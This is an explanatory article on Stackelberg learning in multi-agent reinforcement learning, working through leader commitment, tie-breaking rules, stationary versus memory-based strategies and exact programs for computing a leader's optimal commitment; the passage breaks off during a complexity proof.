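# Stackelberg learning in multi-agent reinforcement learning: how a leader learns a stationary mixed strategy that anticipates its followers

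## What a Stackelberg learner is

A Stackelberg game has a leader, who commits to a strategy first, and one or more followers, who see the commitment and respond to it. A Stackelberg learner is a program that plays the leader's part without knowing the game in advance. Over many rounds, it observes how the followers react to different strategies and searches for the commitment that earns it the highest reward once they have responded. The model suits situations in which one party sets the terms and others adapt. *Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2023) gives the examples of a defender whom attackers can study and a designer who allocates resources knowing that the participants will act strategically. Most of the methods come from multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards by trial and error in a shared environment.

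The name comes from the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, whose 1934 book *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* analysed duopolies, markets with two firms. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and more output from either lowers the price for both. Suppose the profit on each unit is 4,000 minus the two firms' total output. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes about 1,333 units and earns about 1.78 million. If one firm can fix its output first, it makes 2,000 units and earns 2 million, while the other firm's best reply is to make 1,000 units, which earns it 1 million.

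Von Stackelberg's leader commits to a single quantity. Game theorists later let the leader commit to a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over a finite set of actions. In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) worked out what such a leader gains, and Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) showed that linear programming efficiently finds the best mixed commitment in a two-player game. Reinforcement learning researchers took up leadership around the same time. In *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, Littman and Stone (2001) had a fixed Stackelberg leader play against learning programs. Hu and Wellman (2003) then published a learning rule for players who move simultaneously in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*. A year later, in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in Markov games*, Könönen (2004) built the order of leader and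 follower into the learning rule itself.

### One game, three payoffs

Writers on commitment often use the following game. The leader chooses an action from the rows, U or D, and the follower chooses one from the columns, L or R. Each cell lists the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose both players choose at the same time. The leader plays U because it gets one unit more from U than from D whatever the follower does (1 instead of 0 if the follower plays L, 3 instead of 2 if it plays R). A best response is a strategy that gives a player its highest expected payoff given the others' strategies. The follower's best response to U is L, which gives it 1 instead of the 0 it would get from R. The pair (U, L) is a Nash equilibrium because neither player gains by changing only its own strategy. It is the only Nash equilibrium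 in this game, and it gives the leader 1.

If the leader commits to D before the follower moves, the follower gets 1 from R and 0 from L, so it plays R and the leader gets 2. The commitment has to be binding, because once the follower has settled on R, the leader would rather switch to U and get 3. For that reason, Conitzer (2016) points out in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, merely announcing D achieves nothing. The follower would expect the switch and play L.

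A leader that can commit to a mixed strategy does even better. If the leader plays U with probability p, the follower expects a payoff of p from L and 1 − p from R, so it plays R when p is below one half and L when p is above. The leader expects 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p against R, but only p against L.

| Probability of U | Follower's response | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
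| 0 | R | 2 | 1 |
| 0.49 | R | 2.49 | 0.51 |
| 0.50 | R, by the tie rule | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.51 | L | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 1 | L | 1 | 1 |

When the leader plays U with probability exactly one half, the follower is indifferent, and the leader's payoff depends on how the follower breaks the tie: 2.5 if it plays R, 0.5 if it plays L. If it played L, the leader would have no best commitment, because playing U with probability 0.49 beats 0.48, 0.499 beats 0.49, and so on. Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games*, therefore follow the usual convention that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. A leader strategy that is best under this convention, together with the follower's response, forms a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) describes as the most widely used solution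 concept for Stackelberg games. The leader's payoff in this equilibrium is the Stackelberg value, here 2.5. Part of the leader's gain comes from the follower, which now earns 0.5 instead of the 1 it earned both at (U, L) and when the leader committed to D.

Committing to a mixture is different from tossing a coin to decide which action to commit to. With the coin toss, the follower sees the result before it moves, so it answers U with L and D with R, and the leader averages 1.5. To get 2.5, the leader needs a follower that knows the probabilities but not which action was drawn.

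The table also shows why the best commitment is hard to learn. A learner that estimates the follower's switching point will miss it slightly. It loses 0.01 units if it settles on 0.49 and 1.99 if it settles on 0.51. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that this problem extends beyond the example. When both players' payoffs come from a generic random draw, the optimal commitment is, with probability one, either a single action and stable or a true mixture and unstable, meaning that small deviations in the follower's response can undo it.

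Commitment cannot hurt a leader that may commit to mixed strategies. For finite two-player games, von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that a leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as those it gets in the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game. Under the favourable tie rule, this is because the leader can commit to its part of a Nash equilibrium. The follower's part is then a best response, and the follower will choose a different best response only if it is at least as good for the leader. The argument fails for a leader confined to single actions. In matching pennies, where the leader wins if two coins show the same side and the follower wins if they differ, a leader who must show its coin first always loses.

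### Play over many rounds

A learner needs more than one round, so it plays a repeated game. The players play the same game repeatedly, and each observes something of what happened before the next round. The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) sets how much later rewards count, giving a reward t rounds ahead a weight of γᵗ. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) multiplies the discounted sum by 1 − γ, which keeps the total on the scale of a single round. A leader that earns 2.5 in every round then has a value of 2.5 whatever the discount factor, whereas the plain sum at γ = 0.9 would be 25.

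A stochastic game, also called a Markov game, adds states to a repeated game. In each state, the players' joint action determines their rewards and the probabilities of the next state, so a repeated game is a stochastic game with one state. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Vorobeychik and Singh, 2012) gives the example of a patrol boat that guards five targets in Newark Bay and New York Harbor. The state is the boat's position. At each step the boat, the leader, moves along one of the permitted routes, while an attacker either waits or strikes one target and ends the game. If the boat moves to the target under attack, both sides get nothing. Otherwise, the attacker gains the target's value and the leader loses it.

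A stationary strategy assigns each state a fixed probability distribution over actions, regardless of the time or what has happened before. For the boat, it gives the probability of each next move from each position. In a repeated game, it is one mixed strategy played in every round. This rules out tit-for-tat and every other strategy that rewards or punishes the follower for its past actions, so a leader that remembers past play can sometimes earn more. But a stationary strategy makes the follower's problem much easier, and it can be described by a finite set of numbers, which isn't true of every history-dependent strategy.

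That problem is an ordinary single-agent one. Write x(a | s) for the probability that the leader plays action a in state s. If the follower plays b in that state, its expected reward is

r(s, b) = Σₐ x(a | s) · R(s, a, b),

where R is the follower's reward in the game, and the probability that state s′ comes next is

P(s′ | s, b) = Σₐ x(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b),

where T is the game's transition probability. The leader's action has disappeared from both left-hand sides. What remains is a Markov decision process, the standard model of one agent acting in an environment with fixed rules, and standard reinforcement learning applies to it. Vorobeychik and Singh draw the consequence that the follower always has a best response that is itself stationary and picks a single action in each state. The follower has no need to randomise, even when the leader does.

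In the 2×2 game, this decision process has one state and two actions, worth p and 1 − p. In the harbour, the attacker also decides when to strike. With the boat at s, striking target j is worth (1 − x(j | s)) times the target's value, and waiting is worth γ times the attacker's expected value from the boat's next position. The two most valuable targets have no direct route between them, so whenever the boat is at one, an attacker can strike the other without risk. The boat can't prevent this by changing its probabilities, but it can choose how often it visits those targets.

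### The leader's problem has two levels

Let x now stand for the leader's whole strategy and y for the follower's, and let u_L(x, y) and u_F(x, y) be their expected payoffs, discounted where the game runs over time. The leader's problem is

maximise u_L(x, BR(x)) over x, where BR(x) maximises u_F(x, y) over y.

The leader looks for the strategy x that gives it the highest payoff, expecting the follower's response BR(x) to change with x. This is a bilevel problem, because computing each value of the leader's objective requires solving the follower's optimisation problem. If several responses are equally good for the follower, BR(x) is the one the leader prefers. With several followers, BR(x) is an equilibrium among them.

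A leader that does not know the game has no formula for BR and must get its values from play. The direct method is a nested loop. The leader fixes a strategy, the follower trains against it until it finds a best response, and the leader records its own payoff and tries another strategy. Gerstgrasser and Parkes generalise the inner loop to an oracle, meaning any procedure, such as a learning algorithm or an optimisation routine, that takes a leader strategy and returns the followers' correct response.

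Simultaneous learning drops the dependence of y on x. Each player improves its own strategy while treating the other's as fixed, and if the process settles on a pair of mutual best responses, that pair is a Nash equilibrium. The 2×2 game shows how much this changes. Let q be the probability that the follower plays L. The leader's expected payoff works out to

u_L = p + 2(1 − q).

With q fixed, the payoff always rises with p, so a leader that learns this way moves towards U from any starting point, even the best commitment. Once p passes one half, the follower moves towards L, and the pair ends at (U, L), where the leader gets 1. A Stackelberg learner must also account for the second term, 2(1 − q), which falls from 2 to 0 when p crosses one half and q goes from 0 to 1. No further increase in p can offset that loss.

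Littman and Stone measured the same difference in 2001, in experiments now mostly of historical interest. Their learners used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth and usually takes the best one. Their leader, Bully, did not learn. It read both players' payoffs from the matrix, worked out the follower's best response to each of its actions, and always played the action that paid it the most given that response. In the 2×2 game above, Bully would play D and get 2, since it never mixes. Littman and Stone also tested it in chicken, where both players get 3 if both give way and 1 if both press on. If only one presses on, that player gets 3.5 and the other gets 1.5. They ran each experiment 100 times for 30,000 rounds and averaged the payoffs over the last 5,000. Two of the simplest Q-learners playing each other averaged 2.45, with a wide spread between runs.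 Bully, which always presses on in this game, averaged 3.375 against the same learner. It could not have got more, because the learner picked a random action a tenth of the time, so about one round in twenty brought Bully 1 instead of 3.5.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Bully scored 1.20, barely more than the 1.18 scored by two learners, because the best single action to commit to is defection, which the learners end up choosing anyway. A leader's gain from commitment therefore depends on the game as well as on the follower.

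Bowling and Veloso (2000) observed in *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that players who learn at the same time make each other's environment non-stationary. Garrido-Merchán states that a player can treat the others as part of a fixed environment when their strategies are frozen, but not when they are also learning. A follower can therefore treat a stationary leader this way, but the leader cannot do the same with its follower, because the follower changes its behaviour every time the leader tries something new.

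## Choosing what the leader commits to and what the follower observes

A follower's reaction to a new leader strategy depends on how much of that strategy it can see. How much the leader can gain depends on whether its strategy can use only the current state or also what happened before. Two learners that differ on these points solve different problems, even if they use the same payoff table.

### The probabilities or the drawn action

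The leader's 2.5 in the 2×2 game depends on the follower not seeing which action the leader drew. If the follower does see it, a leader that plays U with probability p gets 1 when it draws U and 2 when it draws D, so it averages

p · 1 + (1 − p) · 2 = 2 − p,

which is highest at p = 0. The leader's best commitment is now plain D, worth 2, and any mixing lowers its payoff. Conitzer gives the general reason: if the follower sees the draw, the leader's payoff is an average over its single actions, and an average can't exceed the best of them.

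That argument covers a single round. In a game with several states, the probabilities the leader will use in a later state can influence the follower before the leader draws an action there, so mixing can benefit the leader even when the follower sees every action.

Models differ in whether the follower sees the leader's current action or only its strategy. In *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games*, Bucarey, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2019) let the follower see the strategy, and they note that an older, otherwise very similar model by Breton and co-authors also shows it the action. In *Policy Iteration for Two-Player General-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games*, Kudo and Akimoto (2024) describe a 2020 learning method by Zhang and co-authors in which the follower takes the leader's action as an input and the leader considers only single actions. In a program,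 the only difference may be whether the follower's input includes the leader's current action.

A follower may also know less than the exact probabilities. A later section covers the case where it has to estimate them from past rounds. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, treats commitment as a matter of degree, measured by how much the follower can observe. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* considers a follower that sees the leader's strategy with some probability and otherwise sees nothing.

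The 2×2 game illustrates the effect of such uncertainty. Let r be the probability that the follower sees the leader's strategy, and suppose the leader can't tell whether the follower has seen it. A follower that hasn't seen it has to guess, and its guess doesn't change when the leader changes strategy. If the leader moves from always playing U to playing it half the time, it loses 0.5 through its own action but gains 2r, because a follower that sees the change switches from L to R. Commitment therefore helps the leader only if r is above one quarter. Below that, the leader plays U, the follower expects it to, and the leader gets the Nash payoff of 1.

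According to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014), the equilibrium at intermediate probabilities of observation may match neither the Stackelberg nor the Nash solution. But if a patrol that can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set, and the attacker can strike only one target, the defender's Stackelberg strategy remains an equilibrium strategy. The defender then doesn't need to know whether the attacker has been watching.

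### Who benefits from a tie

A Stackelberg equilibrium is strong if an indifferent follower picks the response that is best for the leader, and weak if it picks the one that is worst for the leader. Bucarey and colleagues trace the weak version to Leitmann and credit Breton and co-authors with formalising both.

In the 2×2 game, the tie-breaking rule determines whether the leader gets 2.5 or 0.5 at p = 0.5, and under the weak rule the leader has no best commitment. Conitzer shows that the strong rule can be justified here without assuming that the follower wants to help the leader. He treats the commitment as the first move of a larger game and requires strategies to be optimal at every point in it. In the only solution, the follower breaks the tie by playing R, because any other response would leave the leader without an optimal first move.

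The leader can avoid relying on how the follower breaks the tie by playing U with probability 0.5 − δ, for a small δ > 0. The follower then strictly prefers R by 2δ, and the leader loses only δ in expected payoff.

This doesn't work in every game. If all the follower's payoffs in the 2×2 game are zero, the follower is indifferent whatever the leader does. The leader plays U and gets 3 under the strong rule or 1 under the weak rule, and no small adjustment removes the difference. The learner's payoff in such a game therefore depends on how its follower breaks ties. For instance, a follower program that takes the first of several equal maxima would always play L. An experimenter has to state the tie rule along with the payoffs and check that the follower uses it.

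In a game with several states, a follower facing a stationary leader has a set of optimal actions in each state, and choosing any action from each set gives an optimal strategy overall. Bucarey and colleagues use this fact to treat breaking ties in the leader's favor as a Markov decision process, with the leader's rewards and only the follower's optimal actions to choose from. Kudo and Akimoto instead make the simpler assumption that the follower's best response is unique or that a fixed rule breaks ties.

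### When the leader needs a memory

With a stationary strategy, the leader can't reward or punish the follower for an earlier move. Vorobeychik and Singh (2012), in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games (Corrected Version)*, show how much this can lower the leader's payoff, using an example they credit to Conitzer. The game starts in state 1, moves to state 2 and then to state 3, and stays there, whatever the players do. In state 1 only the follower's action affects the payoffs, and in state 2 only the leader's does.

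| State | Action | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follower plays L | −M | ε |
| 1 | Follower plays R | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Leader plays U | 0 | −M |
| 2 | Leader plays D | 0 | 0 |

Here M is large and ε is small. Suppose M = 100, ε = 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, and a stationary leader plays U in state 2 with probability u. The follower expects 1 − 90u from L and −90u from R. L is better by 1 whatever u is, so the follower plays L and the leader gets −100.

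A leader with memory can play U if the follower played L and D if it played R. L then gives the follower 1 − 90 = −89 and R gives it 0, so the follower plays R, and the leader gets 0 without carrying out its threat to play U. Since M can be any size, the best stationary strategy can be worse than the best strategy with memory by any amount.

The threat also requires the leader to see what the follower did. In *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues, 2025), each player sees the state and its own past actions, but sees the other's actions only if the state records them. Under that rule, the leader in this example couldn't tell L from R and would get −100 even with a perfect memory.

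In the first version of their paper, Vorobeychik and Singh stated the opposite as a theorem: every discounted stochastic game has a strong Stackelberg equilibrium in which the leader's strategy is stationary. They started from an arbitrary pair of strategies and had the players switch to the best stationary pair after T steps. Because of discounting, this switch has a negligible effect when T is large. They then moved the switch one step earlier, argued that this could only help the leader, and repeated this until the switch came at the first step.

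The mistake is to assume that each such change leaves the follower's earlier moves the same. In the three-state game, if the leader replaces its threat in state 2 with plain D, it still gets 0 from state 2 onwards. But the threat was the follower's only reason to play R in state 1, so without it the follower returns to L. Vorobeychik and Singh identify this backward reasoning as one of two errors. The other was to assume that some leader strategy is optimal in every state at once. The abstract of their paper on the publisher's website still has the original claim, so readers can easily pick up the wrong result.

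The false theorem was a natural guess, because every discounted stochastic game has a Nash equilibrium in stationary strategies. The proof shows that some stationary strategies are best responses to each other, but a Stackelberg leader's strategy usually isn't a best response to the follower's. In the 2×2 game, for example, a leader facing R would do better by always playing U.

Dibangoye and colleagues prove more generally that revising the leader's strategy at a single step by looking ahead can destroy an equilibrium, even if the lookahead uses the correct long-run values for both players.

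### One strategy for every starting state

An agent in an ordinary Markov decision process always has a stationary strategy that is best from every starting state, but a leader may have no such strategy, even when only stationary strategies are compared. Bucarey and colleagues require the leader's strategy in a stationary strong Stackelberg equilibrium to achieve, from each state, the highest value that any stationary strategy achieves from there. They prove that each starting state has a best stationary strategy, but different states may require different strategies, and then this equilibrium does not exist.

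Kudo and Akimoto give a simple case, which they credit to a seminar talk by Jean-Marie, a co-author of Bucarey. The game has two states with identical rules. In each, the leader either holds or pushes, and the follower either stays or leaves.

- If the leader holds and the follower stays, the leader gets 1 and the state doesn't change.
- If the leader holds and the follower leaves, the follower gets x and the game moves to the other state.
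- If the leader pushes, the follower loses y and the game moves to the other state whatever the follower does.

Take x = 1, y = 2 and a discount factor of 0.9. If the leader holds in both states, the follower leaves at every step to collect its 1, and the leader gets nothing. To keep the follower in state 1, the leader can hold there and push in state 2. Leaving would then give the follower 1 now and a penalty of 2 a step later, which is 1.8 after discounting, so it stays. Starting from state 1, the leader earns 1 at every step, a discounted total of 10. Starting from state 2, it must first push the follower out, so its total is 9. The reverse strategy earns 9 from state 1 and 10 from state 2. No stationary strategy earns 10 from both, because the leader would have to make the follower stay in each state while also using that state to punish it for leaving the other.

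In Bucarey and colleagues' own example, the conflict depends on the leader's patience. The game has an entry state and a final state that it never leaves. In the final state, the leader can earn 2 per step while the follower gets 0, or it can be generous, which costs it 2 per step and gives the follower 1. A leader that starts there is never generous. In the entry state, the follower can stay and earn 1 per step, but the leader wants it to move on. The leader can bring this about in two ways:

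- It can promise generosity in the final state. It then gets 1 at once and −2 at every later step, a total of 1 − 2β/(1 − β), where β is its discount factor.
- It can make the entry state unattractive by playing a harmful action there a third of the time. It then gets 0 at once and 2 at every later step, a total of 2β/(1 − β).

When β is below one fifth, the promise is better, so the impatient leader wants to be generous in the final state if the game starts in the entry state, but selfish there if the game starts in the final state. No stationary strategy can do both, so the equilibrium doesn't exist. When β is above one fifth, the leader prefers to be selfish in the final state whichever state the game starts in, and the equilibrium exists.

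The simplest way around the problem is to fix a probability distribution over starting states. Vorobeychik and Singh do this and maximise the leader's average return. Under the strong tie rule, a best stationary strategy exists for any given distribution, by the same argument as for a single starting state. Different distributions can give different strategies, so a learner trained on one distribution has solved the problem only for that distribution. Kudo and Akimoto instead look for Pareto-optimal strategies, meaning that no other strategy does better from one state without doing worse from another. Both strategies in their two-state example are Pareto-optimal.

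In some classes of games, a stationary strong Stackelberg equilibrium always exists:

- In a team game, both players have the same rewards and discount factor. Vorobeychik and Singh treat the pair as one agent that chooses both actions. That agent has a stationary strategy that is best from every state, and each player takes its own part of it. The follower has no reason to deviate, since anything that raised its payoff would also raise the joint payoff, which is already at its maximum.
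- In a zero-sum game with equal discount factors, the follower's best response is always the one that hurts the leader most. The leader therefore chooses the strategy with the best worst case, which is also its Nash strategy, and zero-sum stochastic games have stationary Nash strategies that are optimal from every state.
- In a game with a myopic follower strategy, the follower's best action in a state depends only on the leader's probabilities in that state. Bucarey and colleagues prove that this happens only if the follower ignores future rewards or if the follower's actions don't affect the next state. Changing the leader's strategy in one state then leaves the follower's choices elsewhere as they were, so the leader can improve its strategy state by state, as in an ordinary decision process.

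Existence in this sense means only that one stationary strategy beats all other stationary strategies. The three-state game with the threat belongs to the third class, because neither player affects its transitions. It has a stationary strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader gets −100. Memory does not help in team games, where the pair already gets the highest joint payoff, or in zero-sum games with equal discount factors, where the follower can hold the leader to the value of the game. It also does not help against a follower that ignores future rewards, since later punishment cannot deter it.

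### Players who discount the future differently

The result for zero-sum games does not hold if the players have different discount factors. *Asymmetrically Discounted Stochastic Games* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which every reward is a payment from one player to the other, but the leader is more patient than the follower. In the first example, the leader's discount factor is 0.9 and the follower's is 0.1. The follower starts, and can either wait, with no payment, or pass the move to the leader. The leader can then pay the follower 1 and return the game to the start, or collect 1 from the follower and move the game to a final state where the follower pays it 1 at every later step.

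Collecting is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 to the leader, but it reduces the impatient follower's return by only 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + … = 10/9. If the follower had to commit first, it would wait forever and both players would get 0, because a leader that got the move would always collect.

If the leader commits first, it can promise to pay with probability p and collect otherwise. The follower is willing to pass the move if p is at least (1 − p) · 10/9, so the leader sets p = 10/19. Its value W from the start then satisfies

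W = 0.9 · [p · (−1 + 0.9W) + (1 − p) · 10],

which gives W = 720/109, or about 6.6. The follower still gets 0. As in the 2×2 game, the optimum lies at the edge of a cliff: if p is slightly too low, the follower waits and the leader gets nothing. With equal discount factors, the order of commitment would make no difference to the value of a zero-sum game.

A stationary mixture is enough in that game, but in Bahmani and colleagues' second example the leader also needs memory. The leader's discount factor is again 0.9, and the follower's is 2/3. The game goes with equal probability either straight to the leader or first to the follower. The follower can end the game with a payoff of 0, or take 1 from the leader and give the leader the next move. When the leader moves, it either claims a payment of 1 from the follower at every later step or claims nothing.

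If the game came straight to the leader, the follower had no decision to influence, and the leader should always claim. If the game came through the follower, the leader must claim with probability no higher than 3/4, or the follower will end the game instead. Working out the best strategy under each restriction gives these payoffs:

| Leader's strategy | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|
| Single actions, no memory | 4.05 |
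| Single actions, with memory | 4.05 |
| Mixed actions, no memory | 5.32 |
| Mixed actions, with memory | 6.33 |

Memory adds nothing on its own here, but combined with mixing it adds about 1 to what mixing achieves alone. The leader only needs to count steps, because its turn comes one step later if the game passed through the follower.

Bahmani and colleagues also consider a leader that can pay the follower to accept a plan. In the first example, a single payment of 1/9 at the start replaces the promise to pay back, and the leader gets about 8.89 instead of 6.6. When payments are possible and the discount factors aren't too close together, the leader needs to count steps only for a limited time, and then a fixed rule for each state is enough.

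The discount factor is part of the game in a Stackelberg problem, although many reinforcement learning programs treat it as a training setting to adjust for stability. Giving the two players different discount factors can change who gains from committing, even if the rewards are purely competitive.

### Why learners use stationary strategies all the same

Vorobeychik and Singh kept to stationary strategies after finding their mistake, because a general strategy must give a probability distribution for every possible history and so may have no finite description. In the 2×2 game, each round has four possible outcomes, so ten rounds have 4¹⁰ possible histories, more than a million. A stationary strategy for the same game is one number. Finding the best stationary strategy can still be computationally hard, but a learner can store and adjust a stationary strategy.

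The follower faces an ordinary Markov decision process only if the leader's strategy is stationary. If the leader's actions depend on past play, the follower's best action in a given state can depend on what happened earlier, and a follower that observes only the current state can't represent such a response. The follower also has to trigger a punishment before it can learn that the punishment exists.

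In some games the leader loses nothing by committing to a stationary strategy. The 2×2 game is one of them, provided both players discount equally. The two payoffs in any cell add up to at most 3, and the follower can average 0.5 per round against both U and D by choosing L or R with a coin toss. A best-responding follower therefore never averages less than 0.5, so no leader strategy, however long its memory, can average more than 2.5, which the stationary commitment already achieves. The harbour patrol is another such game, as long as both sides value the targets equally and have the same discount factor.

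Where memory matters, the leader can often keep a stationary strategy and change the definition of the state instead. In an extreme version of this approach, Dibangoye and colleagues turn the whole game into a Markov decision process for the leader. Each state is the set of all distributions over past events that some follower behaviour could have produced under the leader's plan so far. The leader loses nothing by this change, but the new states are complicated, and building them requires knowing the game's rules.

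A learner can more easily add a few recent actions to the state. In the three-state game, it would split state 2 into "state 2 after L" and "state 2 after R". A stationary strategy can then play U in one and D in the other, and the leader gets 0 instead of −100. Vorobeychik and Singh suggest doing the same for patrols where an attack takes several steps, so that the state is the boat's last few moves instead of only its current position. Both players have to see the enlarged state, because otherwise the follower no longer faces an ordinary decision process.

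With two actions per player, storing the last k joint actions multiplies the number of states by up to 4ᵏ, which is 64 for three steps. A fixed window also fails if the punishment comes after the follower's action has left the window. If ten uneventful steps separated states 1 and 2, the leader would have to store eleven steps of history to remember the follower's choice. A single marker for whether the follower has ever played L also preserves that choice and at most doubles the number of states, but the designer has to know in advance which action to record.

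## Computing the exact answer for a known game

When a learner's payoff levels off at 2.3, an experimenter may not be able to tell from the training curve whether the learner is close to the best commitment. The experimenter can check by first running the learner on a small game with known rules and comparing its payoff with the Stackelberg value, computed separately. That value is easy to compute for a matrix game but much harder for a stochastic game.

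### One linear program per follower action

Because the follower never needs to randomise, Conitzer and Sandholm's 2006 method tries each of its actions in turn. For a follower action b, it looks for the mixed strategy that pays the leader most among those that make b a best response. If x(a) is the probability of leader action a, the problem is

maximise Σₐ x(a) · u_L(a, b)

subject to Σₐ x(a) · u_F(a, b) ≥ Σₐ x(a) · u_F(a, b′) for every other follower action b′,

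with x(a) ≥ 0 and Σₐ x(a) = 1.

The objective and the constraints are linear in x, so this is a linear program, which standard solvers can solve in polynomial time. If b is never a best response, its program has no solution and we discard it. The best result among the remaining programs is the Stackelberg value.

The 2×2 game needs two programs, with p again the probability of U:

- **Follower plays L:** maximise p subject to p ≥ 1 − p. The constraint allows any p from 0.5 to 1, so the best choice is p = 1, which gives the leader 1.
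- **Follower plays R:** maximise 2 + p subject to 1 − p ≥ p. The constraint allows any p from 0 to 0.5, so the best choice is p = 0.5, which gives the leader 2.5.

The answer is 2.5. The strong tie rule needs no extra step, because p = 0.5 satisfies the constraints of both programs and the method keeps the better result. The other program helps diagnose a learner stuck near 1, which has probably settled where the follower plays L. The same two programs give the best stationary commitment in the repeated game, since a stationary leader and its follower face the same problem in every round.

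Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, merged these programs into one larger program. They timed both versions on many types of games with 50 actions per player. The merged program was usually faster, except on random zero-sum games. However, preliminary tests suggested that the separate programs might scale better to larger games.

### Stochastic games as a mixed-integer program

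In a stochastic game the follower chooses an action in every state, so with two actions and ten states there are 1,024 follower strategies to try. Even with one of them fixed, the leader's problem is not a linear program, because the follower's incentives in one state depend on the leader's probabilities there multiplied by the value of later states, which depends on the leader's probabilities in those states.

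Vorobeychik and Singh put the whole problem into one program. Its unknowns are the leader's probabilities x(a | s), the follower's choices y(b | s), and the values V_L(s) and V_F(s) of each state to the two players. The follower's return from playing b in state s is

Q_F(s, b) = Σₐ x(a | s) · [R_F(s, a, b) + γ_F · Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a, b) · V_F(s′)],

and Q_L(s, b) is the same expression with the leader's reward, discount factor and values. If μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, the program maximises Σₛ μ(s) · V_L(s) under four sets of constraints, which apply in every state:

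1. x(a | s) ≥ 0 and Σₐ x(a | s) = 1. The leader's probabilities form a distribution.
2. y(b | s) is 0 or 1, and Σ_b y(b | s) = 1. The follower picks exactly one action.
3. 0 ≤ V_F(s) − Q_F(s, b) ≤ (1 − y(b | s)) · Z for every b, where Z is a large constant. The left inequality means that no action is worth more to the follower than V_F(s). For the chosen action, the right-hand side is zero, so that action must be worth exactly V_F(s) and is therefore a best response. For the other actions, the right-hand side is Z and has no effect.
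4. V_L(s) − Q_L(s, b) ≤ (1 − y(b | s)) · Z for every b. The leader's value can't exceed what it gets against the follower's chosen action, and the maximisation pushes it up to that limit.

For a single round of the 2×2 game, setting y(R) = 1 turns the third constraint into p ≤ 0.5 and the fourth into V_L ≤ 2 + p, which gives the linear program for R. If the game repeats, the program returns the unnormalized discounted sum, so an experimenter has to multiply it by 1 − γ to compare it with a learner's average payoff per round. With γ = 0.9, Z = 30 is large enough because every discounted sum lies between 0 and 30. Much larger values are risky because solvers accept a y slightly off 0 or 1, and Z multiplies the error.

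This is a mixed-integer nonlinear program, which is hard to solve because it combines yes-or-no variables with products of unknowns. Vorobeychik and Singh approximate it by restricting the leader's probabilities to a grid of values p₁, …, p_K. A variable d is 1 if the leader uses a given grid value and 0 otherwise. Each product then has the form w = d · F, where F is the expected value of the next state, and linear inequalities can express it:

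F − Z(1 − d) ≤ w ≤ F + Z(1 − d) and −Z · d ≤ w ≤ Z · d.

If d = 1, the first pair forces w = F, and if d = 0, the second pair forces w = 0. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, for which much better solvers exist. The paper's version of the program has a sign error in the follower's return, with a minus instead of a plus before the discounted future value.

In 2012, Vorobeychik and Singh compared the two programs on 100 random games with two actions per player, a discount factor of 0.95 and five grid values.

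| States | Program | Leader's payoff | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Nonlinear | 9.83 | 375 |
| 5 | Grid | 10.16 | 5 |
| 6 | Nonlinear | 9.64 | 1,964 |
| 6 | Grid | 11.26 | 25 |

The grid program can't beat the true optimum, because its strategies are a subset of the leader's options. It most likely scored higher than the nonlinear solver because that solver stopped at local optima, even with ten random restarts. The nonlinear solver also found no feasible solution in a fifth of the games. An exact formulation is therefore a reliable benchmark only if the solver can certify that its answer is the global optimum.

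### What the grid costs in accuracy

A theorem by Vorobeychik and Singh bounds the leader's loss from using a grid. If ε is the largest distance from any probability to the nearest grid value, the leader loses at most ε times the largest value of Σₐ |u_L(a, b)| over the follower's actions b. In the 2×2 game that sum is 1 for L and 5 for R, so the bound is 5ε. With the grid 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, ε is 1/6 and the bound is about 0.83. The actual loss is only 0.17, because the leader plays U with probability 1/3 and gets 2.33. The leader loses nothing if the grid includes 0.5.

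However, the proof requires a grid point near the optimum that leaves the follower's response unchanged, and a coarse grid may have no such point. Suppose the follower in the 2×2 game has a third action, M, which always gives the follower 0.55 and the leader 10. M is a best response only when p is between 0.45 and 0.55, and the grid of thirds has no point in that range. The leader's best payoff on the grid is still 2.33, a loss of 7.67, although the bound is only 3.33. If M gave the follower 0.5 instead, M would be a best response only at p = 0.5, so even a very fine grid would miss it unless the grid included that point.

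The grid answer is still a useful lower bound on the leader's optimal payoff, because the leader could commit to that strategy and the follower's response to it is a true best response. A learner that beats it may have found a strategy between the grid points. An experimenter can check how much the grid matters by solving the program again with a finer grid, though getting the same answer doesn't prove that the answer is optimal.

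### Why the best stationary commitment is hard to find

Letchford and colleagues proved that finding the best stationary commitment is NP-hard for any discount factor above zero. A polynomial-time method for this problem would also give one for a large class of other problems that have no known polynomial-time method. One of these is 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has three parts, such as "x or not-y or z". They proved the result by turning any such list into a game in which the leader can earn 1 if and only if a satisfying assignment exists.

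The game starts by moving to a randomly chosen clause, where the leader picks one of the three parts. The payoffs make the follower's response depend on what the leader has committed to play in a later state that belongs to the variable:

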